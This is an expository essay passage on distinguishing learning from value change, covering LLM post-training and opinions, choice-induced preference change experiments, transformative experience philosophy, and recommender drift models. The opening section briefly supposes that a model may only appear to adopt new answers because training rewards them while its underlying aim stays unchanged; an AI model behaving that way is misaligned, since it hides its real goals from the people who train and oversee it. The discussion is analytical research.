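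Bhatia and colleagues also ran standard tests of knowledge and reasoning and found no decline in performance. Training therefore probably didn't change the models' stances by damaging their abilities, but it could still have done so by adding new ones. A model that hasn't yet learned to answer questions may produce a rambling response that counts as neutral, then appear to acquire an opinion as it learns to answer. The comparison between datasets is better evidence. Both datasets taught the model to follow instructions, so that skill alone can't easily explain why one made it neutral and the other supportive.

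In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled for capability more directly. They chose survey questions whose majority answer differed between two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. They then trained copies of the same models on these questions, varying only the share of answers that came from each group, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. The models' opinions shifted toward the more common answers, including on questions that the training hadn't covered. Post-training sometimes changed the models' scores on eight tests of general ability, but the scores didn't vary systematically with the mix of answers. The differences in opinion are therefore unlikely to reflect differences in general ability.

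These studies measure a model's policy but not the reward it is pursuing. A model that changes its answer may have come to favor the new one, or it may have learned that training rewards the new one while its underlying aim stayed the same. Rerunning the old questions can't distinguish these possibilities, because both predict the new answer.

Rerunning questions can also miss differences between models that currently give similar answers. Liu and colleagues compared Llama models that all leaned Democratic after two stages of training, though some had leaned Republican after the first. When the researchers partly reversed the parameter changes from the final stage, the models that had previously leaned Republican switched 59 percent of their Democratic answers to Republican ones, compared with 1 percent for the models that had leaned Democratic throughout.

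## Measuring whether choosing changes what people prefer

People's ratings of things can change after an event even if the event didn't change their values. For about fifty years, psychologists used ratings taken before and after a choice as evidence that choosing something makes people like it more, but much of the change they measured would have appeared even if choosing had no effect.

### Brehm's experiment

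The psychologist Jack Brehm published the original experiment in 1956, and its design became known as the *free-choice paradigm*. A participant rates a set of goods, chooses between two that she rated about equally, and then rates them all again.

The experimenter needs a cover story to explain this procedure. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) re-enacts such an experiment with simulated participants. The experimenter says there aren't enough of the popular items for everyone, so each participant may choose only between two, supposedly picked at random. After giving the participant the chosen item, the experimenter says that manufacturers want to know how people's opinions of a product change once they have looked it over and left the store.

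Brehm found that people rated the chosen item higher than before and the rejected item lower. Researchers measure this with the *spread*, the change in the chosen item's rating minus the change in the rejected item's. If a woman's rating of the blender she chose rises from 5 to 6, and her rating of the toaster she rejected falls from 5 to 4.5, the spread is 1.5.

The usual explanation is *cognitive dissonance*, a theory that Leon Festinger published in 1957. The toaster's good points and the blender's bad points both conflict with the woman's decision, which makes her uncomfortable. She relieves the discomfort by valuing the blender more and the toaster less. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) explains that the theory predicts more spread after a hard choice than after an easy one, because choosing something she clearly liked better creates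 little conflict. Experiments usually found this pattern.

### How stable preferences produce a spread

In 2010, Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that the experiment would find a spread even if nobody's preferences changed. Ratings are imprecise, so two items with the same rating are rarely worth exactly the same to the person. Her choice shows which one she probably liked better all along, and when she rates them again, that item will tend to come out ahead. (Heterogeneity causes the same selection problem in purchase panels.)

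Suppose the woman gives the blender and the toaster equal ratings, and the true gap between their values, $D$, is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This would be the case if true values varied across appliances with a variance of 1 and each rating added an independent error that also had a variance of 1. If she chooses the better item and her values never change, the chosen item is better by $|D|$, which on average is

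$$\mathbb{E}|D| = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.80$$

The errors in her second ratings average zero, so she later rates the chosen item 0.80 higher on average. An experimenter would record this difference as a spread and conclude that choosing had changed her preferences. If she follows softmax with $\beta = 1$ and sometimes picks the worse item, the spread is 0.41. The spread disappears only if her choice is unrelated to her preferences.

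Stable preferences also explain why hard choices produce more spread. With the same numbers, the average spread is 0.51 for items she first rated one unit apart and −0.20 for items she rated two units apart. Her choice between two items she rated far apart adds little information to her ratings. A large gap between first ratings is also usually partly error, so the second ratings tend to be closer together.

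The negative figure is a counterexample to Chen and Risen's general theorem, which implies that the spread is always positive if stable preferences guide both ratings and choices and the ratings are imprecise. Alós-Ferrer and Shi show in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that the theorem is incorrect as stated, though it holds in a particular case. The error in the theorem doesn't make the older experiments valid, because most of them used items with similar ratings, for which the calculation above gives a positive spread.

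Izuma and Murayama simulated the experiment 10,000 times, with ten participants, 80 items and preferences that never changed. The ratings of chosen and rejected items still spread apart after hard choices, but hardly at all after easy ones. When both items were attractive, most of the spread came from lower ratings of the rejected item, and when both were unattractive, most came from higher ratings of the chosen one. Dissonance theory also predicts this pattern, because rejecting something good or choosing something bad should bother people.

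Many older experiments had a control group that rated the items twice without choosing, but this didn't solve the problem. Researchers measured how much the rating gap between the two items grew, and excluded anyone who had chosen the item they first rated lower, about a quarter of the choosers. Those people's ratings were likely to shift in a way that narrowed the gap. Similar people remained in the control group because researchers couldn't identify them without seeing their choice.

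The error is easiest to see in a 2007 experiment with four-year-olds. For each child, the researchers found three stickers, A, B and C, that the child seemed to like equally. Children who had picked A over B then chose between B and C, and 37 percent of them picked B. Among children who had been given A without choosing it, 53 percent picked B. The researchers concluded that rejecting B had made children like it less. But a child who prefers A to B must rank the stickers ABC, ACB or CAB, and C ranks above B in two of these three orders. If all the orders were equally common before the first choice, about 33 percent of the children who picked A over B would then pick B over C, even if their preferences stayed the same.

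### Rating twice before choosing

Chen and Risen's solution was a control group that rates the items twice before making the same choice. Choosing can't have caused any spread in this group, because the spread appears before the choice. If choosing changes preferences, people who choose after the first rating but before the second should show a larger spread.

In one study, students ranked 15 art prints twice and chose between the two they had first ranked seventh and ninth. *Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose* (Lee and Daunizeau, 2020) later used the same design with ratings of snacks.

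| Experiment | Participants | Spread if they choose between ratings | Spread if they choose after both | *p*-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Risen, small chance of receiving the chosen print | 80 | 2.20 places | 1.75 places | Above 0.50 |
| Chen and Risen, chosen print promised | 100 | 1.94 places | 0.94 places | 0.06 |
| Lee and Daunizeau, snacks | 123 | 5.03 points | 2.64 points | Below 0.001 |

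In every experiment, the group that chose last showed a clear spread. In Chen and Risen's first experiment, some students in that group later picked the print they had first ranked ninth. Before choosing, they had already moved it up by an average of 3.36 places relative to the other print. The traditional comparison, which excludes choosers who picked the lower-ranked item, would have shown a significant effect of choosing in the same data.

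Chen and Risen suspected that their first experiment gave dissonance too little chance to arise, because each student made twelve choices and expected to receive only one of the chosen prints. When the researchers promised students the print they chose, the estimated effect of choosing rose from 0.45 places to 1 place. In that experiment and in Lee and Daunizeau's, about half the spread would have appeared anyway. *Action and Valence Modulate Choice and Choice-Induced Preference Change* (2015) also found a much larger spread when people made their choices between the ratings.

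This control works only if choices reveal as much about preferences in one group as in the other. A student who remembers her second ranking might choose whatever she ranked higher, which would increase the spread in the control group and hide a real effect of choosing. Chen and Risen found little sign of this. In their first experiment, the choice contradicted the second ranking for 10 percent of the students who chose last and 13 percent of those who chose between rankings.

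The timing of the choice matters too, because values may drift for reasons unrelated to it. Suppose the true gap between two items takes a random step with a variance of 0.5 between consecutive stages of the experiment. The average spread is then 0.98 for people who rate, choose and rate again, but 0.85 for people who rate twice and then choose. The second group's choices partly reflect drift after their last rating, so they are less closely related to that rating. An experimenter would find a difference of 0.13 even if choosing had no effect. Chen and Risen largely avoided this by having both groups make choices between the two rankings, using unrelated prints for the group that would make the critical choice last. With that extra stage, the second group's spread in this example is 1.01, so drift no longer looks like an effect of choosing.

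### Choices that reveal nothing about preferences

Another solution is to make sure that people's existing preferences can't affect their choices. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) had 21 people rate how happy they would be to vacation at each of 80 destinations. They then gave the participants a task that was supposedly about subliminal decisions. On each trial, the participant picked the left or right of two destinations that she was told would flash on the screen too briefly to see. The screen actually showed only strings of meaningless symbols. After each choice, it showed the names of two destinations, usually ones the participant had rated equally, and marked the one she had supposedly picked.

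People later rated the destinations they had "chosen" higher than before, while their ratings of the rejected ones didn't change. In two other groups, a computer openly made the choice, and people's ratings didn't change significantly. This suggests that people have to believe they chose a destination to rate it higher, and that seeing it marked as selected isn't enough.

The evidence is weaker than it first appears. The rise for the chosen destinations was statistically significant, but the difference between the changes for chosen and rejected destinations was not significant at the usual two-sided threshold. The choices were also hypothetical. *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression* (2017) reports a later experiment, with 44 people and pictures of landscapes, that found no effect of blind choices. The researchers weren't surprised, because they expected the effect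 to be small.

Blind choices can also fail as a test if researchers measure the result badly. In a 2010 experiment, children made a blind choice, and the researchers then used a second blind choice to test whether the children's preferences had changed. As Izuma and Murayama point out, a blind choice can't show what a child prefers.

Other researchers have secretly swapped the options, so that people received the one they rejected and believed they had chosen it. If people then like it more, their earlier preference can't easily explain why, since it favored the other option. Johansson and colleagues (2013) concluded from an experiment of this kind that choices can affect later preferences.

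Izuma and Murayama also review a method in which people never choose directly between the two items being compared. Suppose a woman gives items $a$ and $b$ the same rating. The experimenter has her choose between $a$ and something she rated higher, and between $b$ and something she rated lower. She will probably reject $a$ and choose $b$, so if choosing changes preferences, she should later rate $b$ higher than $a$. The selection problem returns if the experimenter discards people who choose differently than expected. In the study that introduced the method, the effect remained significant when the researchers kept everyone, but this analysis can't measure the effect's size accurately because it counts some rejected items as chosen.

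### How much of the effect remains

Izuma and Murayama combined four experiments that used either blind choices or Chen and Risen's control group. The average effect was 0.26 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42. An earlier analysis of 18 studies without these corrections found 0.61.

More evidence has since raised the corrected estimate. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 studies with 2,191 participants. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.49. They found no evidence that the result was due to journals publishing mainly positive findings. All 43 studies used designs meant to remove the artifact, so the estimate depends on how well those designs worked.

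Some experiments still find no effect. In *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* (2013), participants compared the items directly instead of rating them one at a time, so the researcher didn't have to assume that equal ratings meant indifference. Choosing had no detectable effect. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021), a large preregistered online experiment, also found no effect of choosing on decisions under risk. Choosing probably does raise people's ratings of snacks, pictures and similar things a little, but we shouldn't assume that it affects every kind of preference.

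### Whether the remaining effect is a change in values

Even if choosing the blender raises a woman's rating of it, she may not have started to value anything new. Three explanations of the effect have different implications for her values.

Under dissonance theory, someone who has chosen a blender revises her opinion of it to feel better about her decision. She may start to care more about what the blender does well, which would be a change in values. Or she may persuade herself that it is sturdier than it is, which would be a false belief, not a new value.

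The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in 1967 that people work out what they like by observing their own behavior, a process he called *self-perception*. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* (2020) describes an experiment in which people chose a favorite jam and researchers secretly switched it for another. Participants then explained why they had chosen the substitute, which suggests that people don't always have direct access to the reasons for their choices.

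Self-perception is a kind of learning about a fixed taste. If the woman remembers only that she rated the blender and toaster equally and then chose the blender, she knows only what an outside observer would know. If she trusts that she chose the better item, then under the distribution used earlier she should conclude that the blender is worth 0.80 more to her on average. She would then be making the same inference that was an artifact in the experimenter's calculation. Self-perception can also mislead, as when someone wrongly concludes that her blind choice of Greece over Thailand revealed a hidden preference, even though her taste may not have changed.

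Lee and Daunizeau propose instead that ratings change because people think harder about the options while deciding. When two snacks seem equally good, a person keeps reconsidering them until she is confident enough to choose. On this account, she chooses what she has come to like, and no change is needed afterward. Lee and Daunizeau found that participants were more certain of their ratings after choosing than before. The later ratings also predicted 79 percent of people's choices, compared with 69 percent for the earlier ratings.

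Thinking harder about a choice could lead to either learning or value change. Lee and Pezzulo (2026), in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, give the example of someone who rates a chocolate bar and an orange highly because both taste good. When she has to choose between them, taste doesn't settle it, so she considers health and picks the orange. Afterward, she rates the orange higher because health is still on her mind. If she hadn't noticed before how much healthier the orange was, she learned something. If she already knew this and now gives health more weight, we face the same question as with the butter buyer for whom health became salient.

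Lee and Pezzulo also explain why deliberation must add something new to have a real effect. If people only read the same underlying values more precisely, any spread would come from noise in the ratings. They cite an analysis of several earlier experiments that ran the calculation backward, from the later ratings to the earlier ones. If the spread were pure noise, reversing the order shouldn't matter, but the later ratings contained more information about people's choices. This is evidence against noise alone, though people may also get better at using the rating scale with practice.

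### Observations that would separate the explanations

If deliberation causes the spread, as Lee and Daunizeau propose, people who are sure of their first ratings should show less of it because they have less to reconsider. Dissonance, they argue, should instead be greatest when someone is certain that two items are equally good, since nothing then justifies preferring one. They found less spread among items people had been more certain about. Spread was also greater when people were more confident in their choices, whereas Lee and Daunizeau expected dissonance to follow choices made with little confidence.

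These results favor deliberation, but not decisively. Lee and Daunizeau say that they derived the predictions for dissonance themselves and that critics could reasonably dispute those predictions. Someone who is unsure of a rating probably also rates less consistently, which can increase the artificial spread, so researchers need the choose-last control group here too. Self-perception also makes the same prediction about certainty as deliberation. If the woman is already more certain of the gap between the blender and the toaster, so that its variance is 0.04 instead of 1, her choice should shift her estimate by only 0.16 instead of 0.80.

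Testing people who forget their choices could help separate these two explanations. A woman who has forgotten choosing the blender can't use that choice as evidence about her tastes, but she may still rate the blender higher because of something she noticed while deciding. A 2001 study reported that people with amnesia showed a spread for choices they didn't remember. But Chen and Risen's control group showed a spread before choosing, so an experimenter would have to show that the spread in people with amnesia is larger than in a control group with the same memory problems. Even then, people might have revised their opinion of the item before forgetting the choice.

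We would also like to know how long the effect lasts. If the woman discovered something about the blender, her new rating should last about as long as her memory of the discovery. A change caused by a temporary focus on one feature should fade sooner. *When Flexibility Is Stable* (2012) reviews older experiments with conflicting results. In one, the spread for books was as large after 30 minutes as immediately after the choice. In another, ratings of jobs had returned to their original level after 90 minutes. We can't infer from either result how long a true effect lasts, because the experiments didn't remove the artifact.

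A 2012 study by Sharot and four colleagues used a control when it tested people again after three years. Izuma and Murayama note that it reported a significant difference from the control immediately after the choice, but none three years later. The control choices also came three years after the others, and people's consistency may have changed by then. The study is therefore weak evidence that the effect lasts. Even a lasting effect could be learning or value change, since people can keep a new belief for as long as a new taste.

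Knowing when the change happens would also help. Davydova, Sheronova and colleagues (2023), in *Neurochronometry of choice-induced preference changes*, propose applying brief magnetic pulses to the brain during the choice or just after it. If pulses during the choice reduced the spread and later ones didn't, this would support deliberation over dissonance as the explanation, provided that the earlier pulses didn't just make people choose more randomly.

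Deliberation can't explain any effect of blind choices on preferences, because people don't see the options until they have chosen. To tell self-perception from dissonance, researchers could reveal afterward that no destinations had flashed on the screen, and then ask for new ratings. Participants who had taken their choices as evidence of their tastes would have a reason to return to their old ratings. If they kept the new ones, self-perception would be a less likely explanation, although people sometimes hold on to beliefs after the evidence for them has been discredited.

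For ordinary choices, an analyst can ask about features as well as overall liking, as researchers did in the snack experiments that Lee and Pezzulo reanalyzed. Suppose the woman rates how tasty and how healthy the orange is before and after choosing it. If she comes to think the orange is healthier, and this explains her higher overall rating, her beliefs changed. If she rates its taste and healthiness as she did before but likes it more overall, she may be giving health more weight. To find out whether that is a lasting change in her values, the analyst should ask again on another day and include healthy foods that weren't part of the choice.

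## Judging experiences that both inform and change a person

Someone deciding whether to have a first child may not know what parenthood will be like or what she will care about once she is a parent, whereas someone choosing between a blender and a toaster already knows roughly what it would be like to own either.

The philosopher L. A. Paul named these two kinds of change in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. An experience is *epistemically transformative* if it teaches a person something she couldn't have known without it. One of Paul's examples is tasting durian, a pungent fruit whose taste nobody can learn from a description. An experience is *personally transformative* if it changes what a person cares about, such as her core preferences or life goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* uses becoming a parent as its main example of an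 experience that does both.

A person can learn from an experience without their values changing, and the reverse is also possible. Tasting durian teaches someone what it tastes like but probably leaves their goals as they were. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2019; draft 2018) gives the example of Erik, who loves white-knuckle theme parks. He expects to have lost that taste by ninety, though he may learn nothing new about roller coasters.

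### Why before-and-after comparison fails

Pettigrew spent more than a decade deciding whether to adopt a child. He noticed that some of his friends who became parents liked their friends as much as ever, but now valued time with their child more.

Suppose a woman values an evening with friends at 5 both before and after she has a child. Beforehand, she thinks an evening with a child would be worth 3, and afterward she values it at 8. A simple model calculates this value by multiplying the closeness she expects by the weight she gives to closeness. In this example, she expected 3 units of closeness and found 4, and the weight rose from 1 to 2.

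| Value of an evening with the child | With what she knew before | With what she knows now |
|---|---|---|
| By her old values | 3 | 4 |
| By her new values | 6 | 8 |

An analyst sees only the 3 and the 8. To find out how much of the change came from learning, the analyst also needs the 4, what the evening would be worth to someone who knew what a parent knows but still had the old values. That person would rather see her friends, so learning alone would not have changed the woman's choice. If that number were 8 instead of 4, learning would explain the whole change.

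Even with all four numbers, the split depends on which change we make first. The knowledge accounts for 1 of the 5 points if we add it before the new values, and 2 if we add it after them.

Asking separately about beliefs and values could work for the woman with the spreadsheet, because a sentence or two could describe each outcome completely. If Paul is right, no description of parenthood is complete for someone who hasn't experienced it. A woman without children then can't say how much she would value parenthood, because she can't yet imagine it, and once she can, her answer may reflect her new values.

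A parent who says "now I see what matters" may be reporting a discovery or expressing a new value. She would probably use the same words for either, because her old priorities look like mistakes by her new values. Her memory may not help her much in telling which it is. Bailey (2023) argues in *What must be lost* that someone whose emotional outlook changes may no longer know what her earlier experiences were like, or understand why her earlier values made sense.

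### What a randomized experiment would leave open

Paul and Healy (2018), in *Transformative Treatments*, argue that even an ideal experiment wouldn't solve this problem. Researchers can never observe the same person both with and without a treatment, so they randomly assign people to two groups and compare the averages, using the untreated group to show how the treated group would have turned out without the treatment.

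In one thought experiment, psychologists ask undergraduates how they feel about becoming vampires, and then a vampire bites a randomly chosen half of them. Later, the unbitten students feel the same as before, while the bitten students all strongly prefer being vampires, describe their lives as richer and don't want to go back. It would be odd to conclude that the bitten students had wanted to be vampires all along, since the bite gave them a vampire's preferences. But we know the bite did this only because it is part of the story. The data would have been the same if the bite had revealed preferences the students already had.

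Their second case is closer to real research, which has examined whether studying economics makes people more selfish. Suppose psychologists randomly assign students to an introductory economics course and find that it does. Random assignment rules out that selfish students simply choose economics, but it doesn't show why the course has this effect. The course may have indoctrinated the students, or it may have given them the tools to make choices they had always wanted to make. Either way, taking the course makes the students more selfish, so comparing them with the control group can't distinguish the two explanations.

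Paul and Healy consider whether more careful measurement would help. The psychologists could group students by how selfish they were beforehand to find out which groups the course affects most. That would refine the estimate of the course's effect without explaining the effect. They could also ask the students, but a student may say the course made her more rational because she has absorbed its ideology, or say it transformed her because she is embarrassed by how foolish she used to be.

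The other problem is that after the bite, the vampires and the control group judge their lives by different values. Paul and Healy compare a transformative treatment to an experiment in which an assistant pushes the subjects out of a side door and brings in different people. Suppose the vampires rate their lives at 8 out of 10 and the control group rates theirs at 6, so the psychologists report a gain of 2. If a vampire's life would rate only 5 by human values, the bite made the students 1 point worse off by their original values. If a human life would rate only 3 by vampire values, it made them 5 points better off by their new values. The experiment measures neither effect, so we can't learn from it by whose values the students are better off.

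Paul and Healy's conclusion that a transformative treatment "breaks the inferential structure" of the experiment seems too strong. The control group still shows how the bitten students would have answered if they hadn't been bitten. The experiment therefore establishes that the bite caused the higher ratings, but not why the ratings rose or whether the students benefited.

Researchers could also vary the treatment. Suppose a second economics course taught the same methods of reasoning with examples about giving to charity. If the methods only help students act on selfish preferences they already had, this course should make them about as selfish as the first one did. If it doesn't, the first course's examples probably changed what students wanted, though the charity examples might have done so too. Paul and Healy present their argument as a challenge to develop new methods, and such comparisons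 might be a start.

### Asking people who have had the experience

A person facing such a choice can ask others who have already made it. In the talk *The Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) imagines someone with one chance to become a vampire. Her friends and family have all become vampires already, and they tell her it is wonderful. This is good evidence that she would be glad afterward too. But they are judging as vampires, so their agreement is poor evidence that she would be better off by the values she has now.

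Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa reply to Paul with the example of a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience but can't describe it, and it seems rational to look without knowing what the experience will be like. This is a convincing reply about whether the choice can be rational, but it doesn't help an analyst tell learning from value change, because the box might show people something good or change what they find good.

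Testimony can also be hard to apply to oneself. In an example from the philosopher Sarah Moss, half of the people who go through childbirth call it miraculous, but only 10 percent of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who hasn't decided whether to have an epidural can't assume that her own chance is 50 percent. Prospective parents may also differ from the parents they ask in ways that neither group has noticed.

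Other philosophers doubt that parenthood is so unfamiliar. Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling already has some evidence of what it is like. Paul answers that such a person may have had the transformative experience earlier, in which case a first child wouldn't be epistemically transformative for her. If her priorities still change when she has her own child, an analyst has less reason to attribute the change to new information.

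### Choosing without knowing what an experience is like

Paul's best-known conclusion is that people can't make transformative choices rationally. Bykvist and Stefánsson (2017), in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice*, call this surprising and specify that Paul claims such choices can't be rational if we assume what she sees as our culture's usual picture of rational decision-making. In that picture, a person imagines what each possible future would be like for her and chooses the one she values most.

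If Paul is right, choices of this kind are also weak evidence about reward, because an analyst can't assume that people choose what they expect to value most. Having a child, for example, wouldn't show that someone had valued parenthood highly beforehand.

Unfamiliarity alone doesn't seem to prevent rational choice. Suppose a man thinks durian is equally likely to be worth 4 or −2 to him. Its expected value is 1, so he should try it if the alternative is worth 0. He needs to know the possible values and their probabilities, but not the taste. Paul objects that someone who calculates like this isn't choosing based on what the experience is like, and that an authentic choice requires a person to assign the values herself instead of borrowing them from others.

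Paul proposes that people choose for the sake of *revelation*, by asking whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they will become. Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, finds an important grain of truth in her approach for new tastes in a safe setting. The approach suits the man with the durian better than it suits parenthood, because a person who has a child out of curiosity leaves the child's interests out of the decision.

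When an experience is personally transformative, knowing the probabilities of its outcomes doesn't settle which values to judge them by. Even if the woman in the earlier example knew exactly how close she would be to her child, she would still have to decide whether to count an evening together as 4, by her old values, or 8, by her new ones.

### Weighing the values of different selves

Pettigrew's answer is to count both. He treats a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves, and lets the value of an outcome be a weighted average of what it is worth to each of them:

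$$U(o) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, U_i(o), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

where $U_i$ is the reward of self $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its weight. The person then chooses the option with the highest expected value of $U$.

One of his examples is Aneri, who can train as a police officer or work in conservation. She would find police work frustrating now because it leaves little room for self-direction. But she knows that people tend to adopt values that fit their jobs, and that as an officer she would probably come to value conformity more. The version below uses invented numbers and adds a past self who dreamed of joining the police.

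| | Police | Conservation |
|---|---|---|
| By her past values | 8 | 4 |
| By her present values | 2 | 6 |
| By the values she would have in that job | 7 | 6 |
| Average with weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Average with weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 | 6.2 | 5.6 |

The choice depends on the weights, which the rule does not specify, and on measuring every self's values on one scale. If the future officer's 7 should be 8.4 on that scale, police work wins with the first set of weights too. Pettigrew proposes ways to match the scales, but it is unclear whether any of them works. Paul has also objected that the method treats a person's future selves as if they were other people.

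To apply the rule, Aneri still has to know whether she would be learning or changing her values. Pettigrew averages values, but not beliefs, across selves. He argues that all of a person's selves want accurate beliefs, so none of them can complain if she relies on her best present estimate of the facts. They have no such shared aim for values. If Aneri expects to discover that police work suits the values she already has, she should rate it at 7 now, and with the first set of weights its average rises to 7.2. If she expects her values to change instead, her present rating stays at 2 and conservation wins.

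Pettigrew has applied the same approach to nudges, which are policies that steer people toward a choice without removing the alternatives. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Paul and Sunstein later pointed out that people may approve of a nudge afterward only because it changed their values. Pettigrew proposes instead to judge a nudge by the weighted values of all of a person's selves.

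### Learning to value something

Some philosophers would say that a new value can itself be a discovery. On one such view, there are objectively correct values, and how much a person values something is her best estimate of how much it is really worth:

$$U_t(o) = \sum_i P_t(V_i \text{ is correct})\, V_i(o)$$

A change in a person's beliefs can look like a change in their values. Pettigrew gives the example of Effie, who at 20 thinks a soldier's life is equally likely to be worth 9 or 1, and so values it at 5. If by 30 she is 90 percent sure that it is worth 9, she will value it at 8.2.

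Pettigrew rejects this view because it requires too many facts about value, such as whether a life in physics is better than a life in a band, and by exactly how much.

Pettigrew's example of Fernando suggests another reason for doubt. Fernando wants a tenth of his pension to go to charity, but he knows that when he retires he will want his children to have it. A Bayesian who expected to learn that his children should come first would already have moved toward that view. Pettigrew thinks Fernando may reasonably keep his current view. He compares Fernando to someone who has just taken magic mushrooms and knows he will soon be confident that he is floating in outer space, but has no reason to start believing it now. So an experience can give someone a strong sense of insight without teaching them anything.

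In *Aspiration* (2018), Callard also treats acquiring a value as a kind of learning, but focuses on people who work at it. Someone may take up classical music before she can hear what is good about it. In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard says such a person knows her appreciation is defective and is trying to improve it. Stigler and Becker would say the listener always wanted music appreciation and became better at producing it. Callard denies we can explain this kind of learning as satisfying values a person already has.

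On Callard's account, learning and value change can be the same event. The listener's reward has changed, so this is value change under the definitions used here. It is also learning in Callard's sense, because the listener has come to grasp a value she had only dimly understood. Callard thinks becoming a parent is often like this too, since many people think and read about parenthood for a long time before they decide.

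On this account, an analyst could look for signs of aspiration in what a person did before her taste changed. An aspiring listener buys concert tickets while the music still bores her, and seeks out people who can explain what she is missing. Someone whose taste merely drifted would have had no reason to do either. The analyst also shouldn't take those early purchases as evidence that the aspiring listener enjoyed the concerts.

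But effort alone doesn't show that someone is learning. A recruit to a cult may also feel that he doesn't yet appreciate its teachings, and study hard until he does. To say that the listener learned something and the recruit didn't, we have to judge that the music deserves devotion and the teachings don't, which we can't determine from any record of their choices.

### Evidence that could still bear on a case

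An analyst who can reach a person before the experience can give her the relevant facts, as in an information probe. The analyst can then ask whether those facts would change what she would choose if she stayed as she is, and whether she would welcome coming to care about different things.

If the facts alone lead her to the preference she later adopts, learning is probably enough to explain it. Her answer to the second question matters for whether the change is good for her, but it doesn't distinguish learning from a change in values. Pettigrew describes a man called Giang who values only seriousness and would like to value frivolity a little more. If he succeeds, his values will have changed with his full approval.

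A person's earlier refusal of a change can also help show whether they have learned something or their values have changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune. The socialist tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Suppose he later keeps the money and says he has learned how the world works. If he can't name a fact he didn't know when he was young, a change in his values is the better explanation.

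Other people can help supply the number missing for the new mother, which is the value of an evening with the child to someone with a parent's knowledge but the old values. A woman who had raised a younger brother might already know how close she would be to a child of her own. If she also had the values the first woman held before motherhood, she would rate the evening at 4 before becoming a parent and at 8 afterward. The 4 is the missing number, and it implies that most of the change comes from new values.

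But raising her brother may already have changed what she cared about. Her first rating might then be 6, and the analyst would overestimate the effect of learning. People who have only watched close friends become parents have probably learned less, but their values are less likely to have changed. They might give a rating of 3.5, which would lead the analyst to underestimate the effect of learning. If the groups are otherwise similar, the missing number should lie between the two ratings.

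## Telling exploration from changed interests in recommender systems

Most changes in what people enjoy are much smaller than those that come with becoming a parent. Recommender systems, the programs that choose which films, songs or posts to show someone, constantly have to assess these smaller changes, usually from only a record of what the person watched, clicked or skipped.

A woman who watches thrillers on a streaming service opens three documentaries in a row. She may be exploring, and go back to thrillers next week. Her interests may have changed. Or the service may have shown her little else.

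Even if her interests have changed for good, the cause could be learning or a change in values. She may have found that she likes documentaries, having hardly tried them before, or she may have stopped caring for suspense. Most recommender models don't separate the two, because either way the service should show her more documentaries tonight.

### Weighing three documentaries

The following numbers are invented. They assume that her screen always offers as many thrillers as documentaries.

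| | Probability beforehand | Chance that she picks a documentary | Probability after 3 documentaries | Probability after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her interests changed | 2% | 90% | 29% | 71% |
| She is in an exploratory burst | 10% | 70% | 69% | 29% |
| Nothing is different | 88% | 10% | 2% | Almost 0 |

After three documentaries, a changed interest has a weight of $0.02 \times 0.9^3$, or 0.015, and a burst has a weight of $0.10 \times 0.7^3$, or 0.034. Bursts start out five times as likely, and each documentary multiplies the odds of a change over a burst by only 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. A change becomes the more likely explanation after seven documentaries in a row.

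A thriller is much stronger evidence. Someone in a burst picks one 30 percent of the time, and someone with changed interests only 10 percent of the time, so a single thriller divides the odds of a change by three. If she watches one after the ten documentaries, the probability of a change falls from 71 to 45 percent.

The answer also depends on how long bursts last. The table assumes that a burst continues throughout. If a burst instead has a 20 percent chance of ending after each view, a change in interests becomes more likely than a burst at the fourth documentary, and its probability reaches 95 percent at the tenth. A service could estimate the chance of a burst ending from the histories of other viewers who tried something new.

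### What each model counts as drift

In 2009 Yehuda Koren published a well-known model of film ratings in which tastes vary over time. It describes film $i$ by a list of numbers $q_i$, which might reflect how suspenseful or factual it is, and describes the viewer by how much she likes each quality. In a simplified form, her predicted rating on day $t$ is

$$\hat{r}_i(t) = b_i(t) + q_i \cdot p(t), \qquad p(t) = p + \alpha\, d(t) + e_t$$

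Here $b_i(t)$ accounts for the film's popularity and how generously she rates at the time. Her taste $p(t)$ has a lasting part $p$, a gradual trend $\alpha\, d(t)$, and a deviation $e_t$ for that day alone. Because each film's description is fixed, any lasting trend in which kinds of film she likes has to appear as drift in her taste, even if it came from learning that documentaries were better than she had thought.

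Other systems keep separate estimates of short-term and long-term interests. Suppose documentaries were 10 percent of her viewing, and each new view gets a weight of 0.3 in the fast estimate and 0.02 in the slow one. After three documentaries in a row, the estimates are 69 and 15 percent. After ten, they are 97 and 26 percent. In such a model, a change counts as drift once it lasts long enough to move the slow estimate. A long burst of temporary interest can therefore count as drift, and a sudden but permanent change looks like a passing mood at first.

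Change-point detection assumes that her tastes stay constant until some date and then jump. With the numbers above, each documentary multiplies the evidence for a jump by nine, and each thriller divides it by nine. The service reports a change when the evidence passes a threshold. Anything that lastingly alters what she picks will trigger a report, including a redesigned home screen or a relative starting to use her account.

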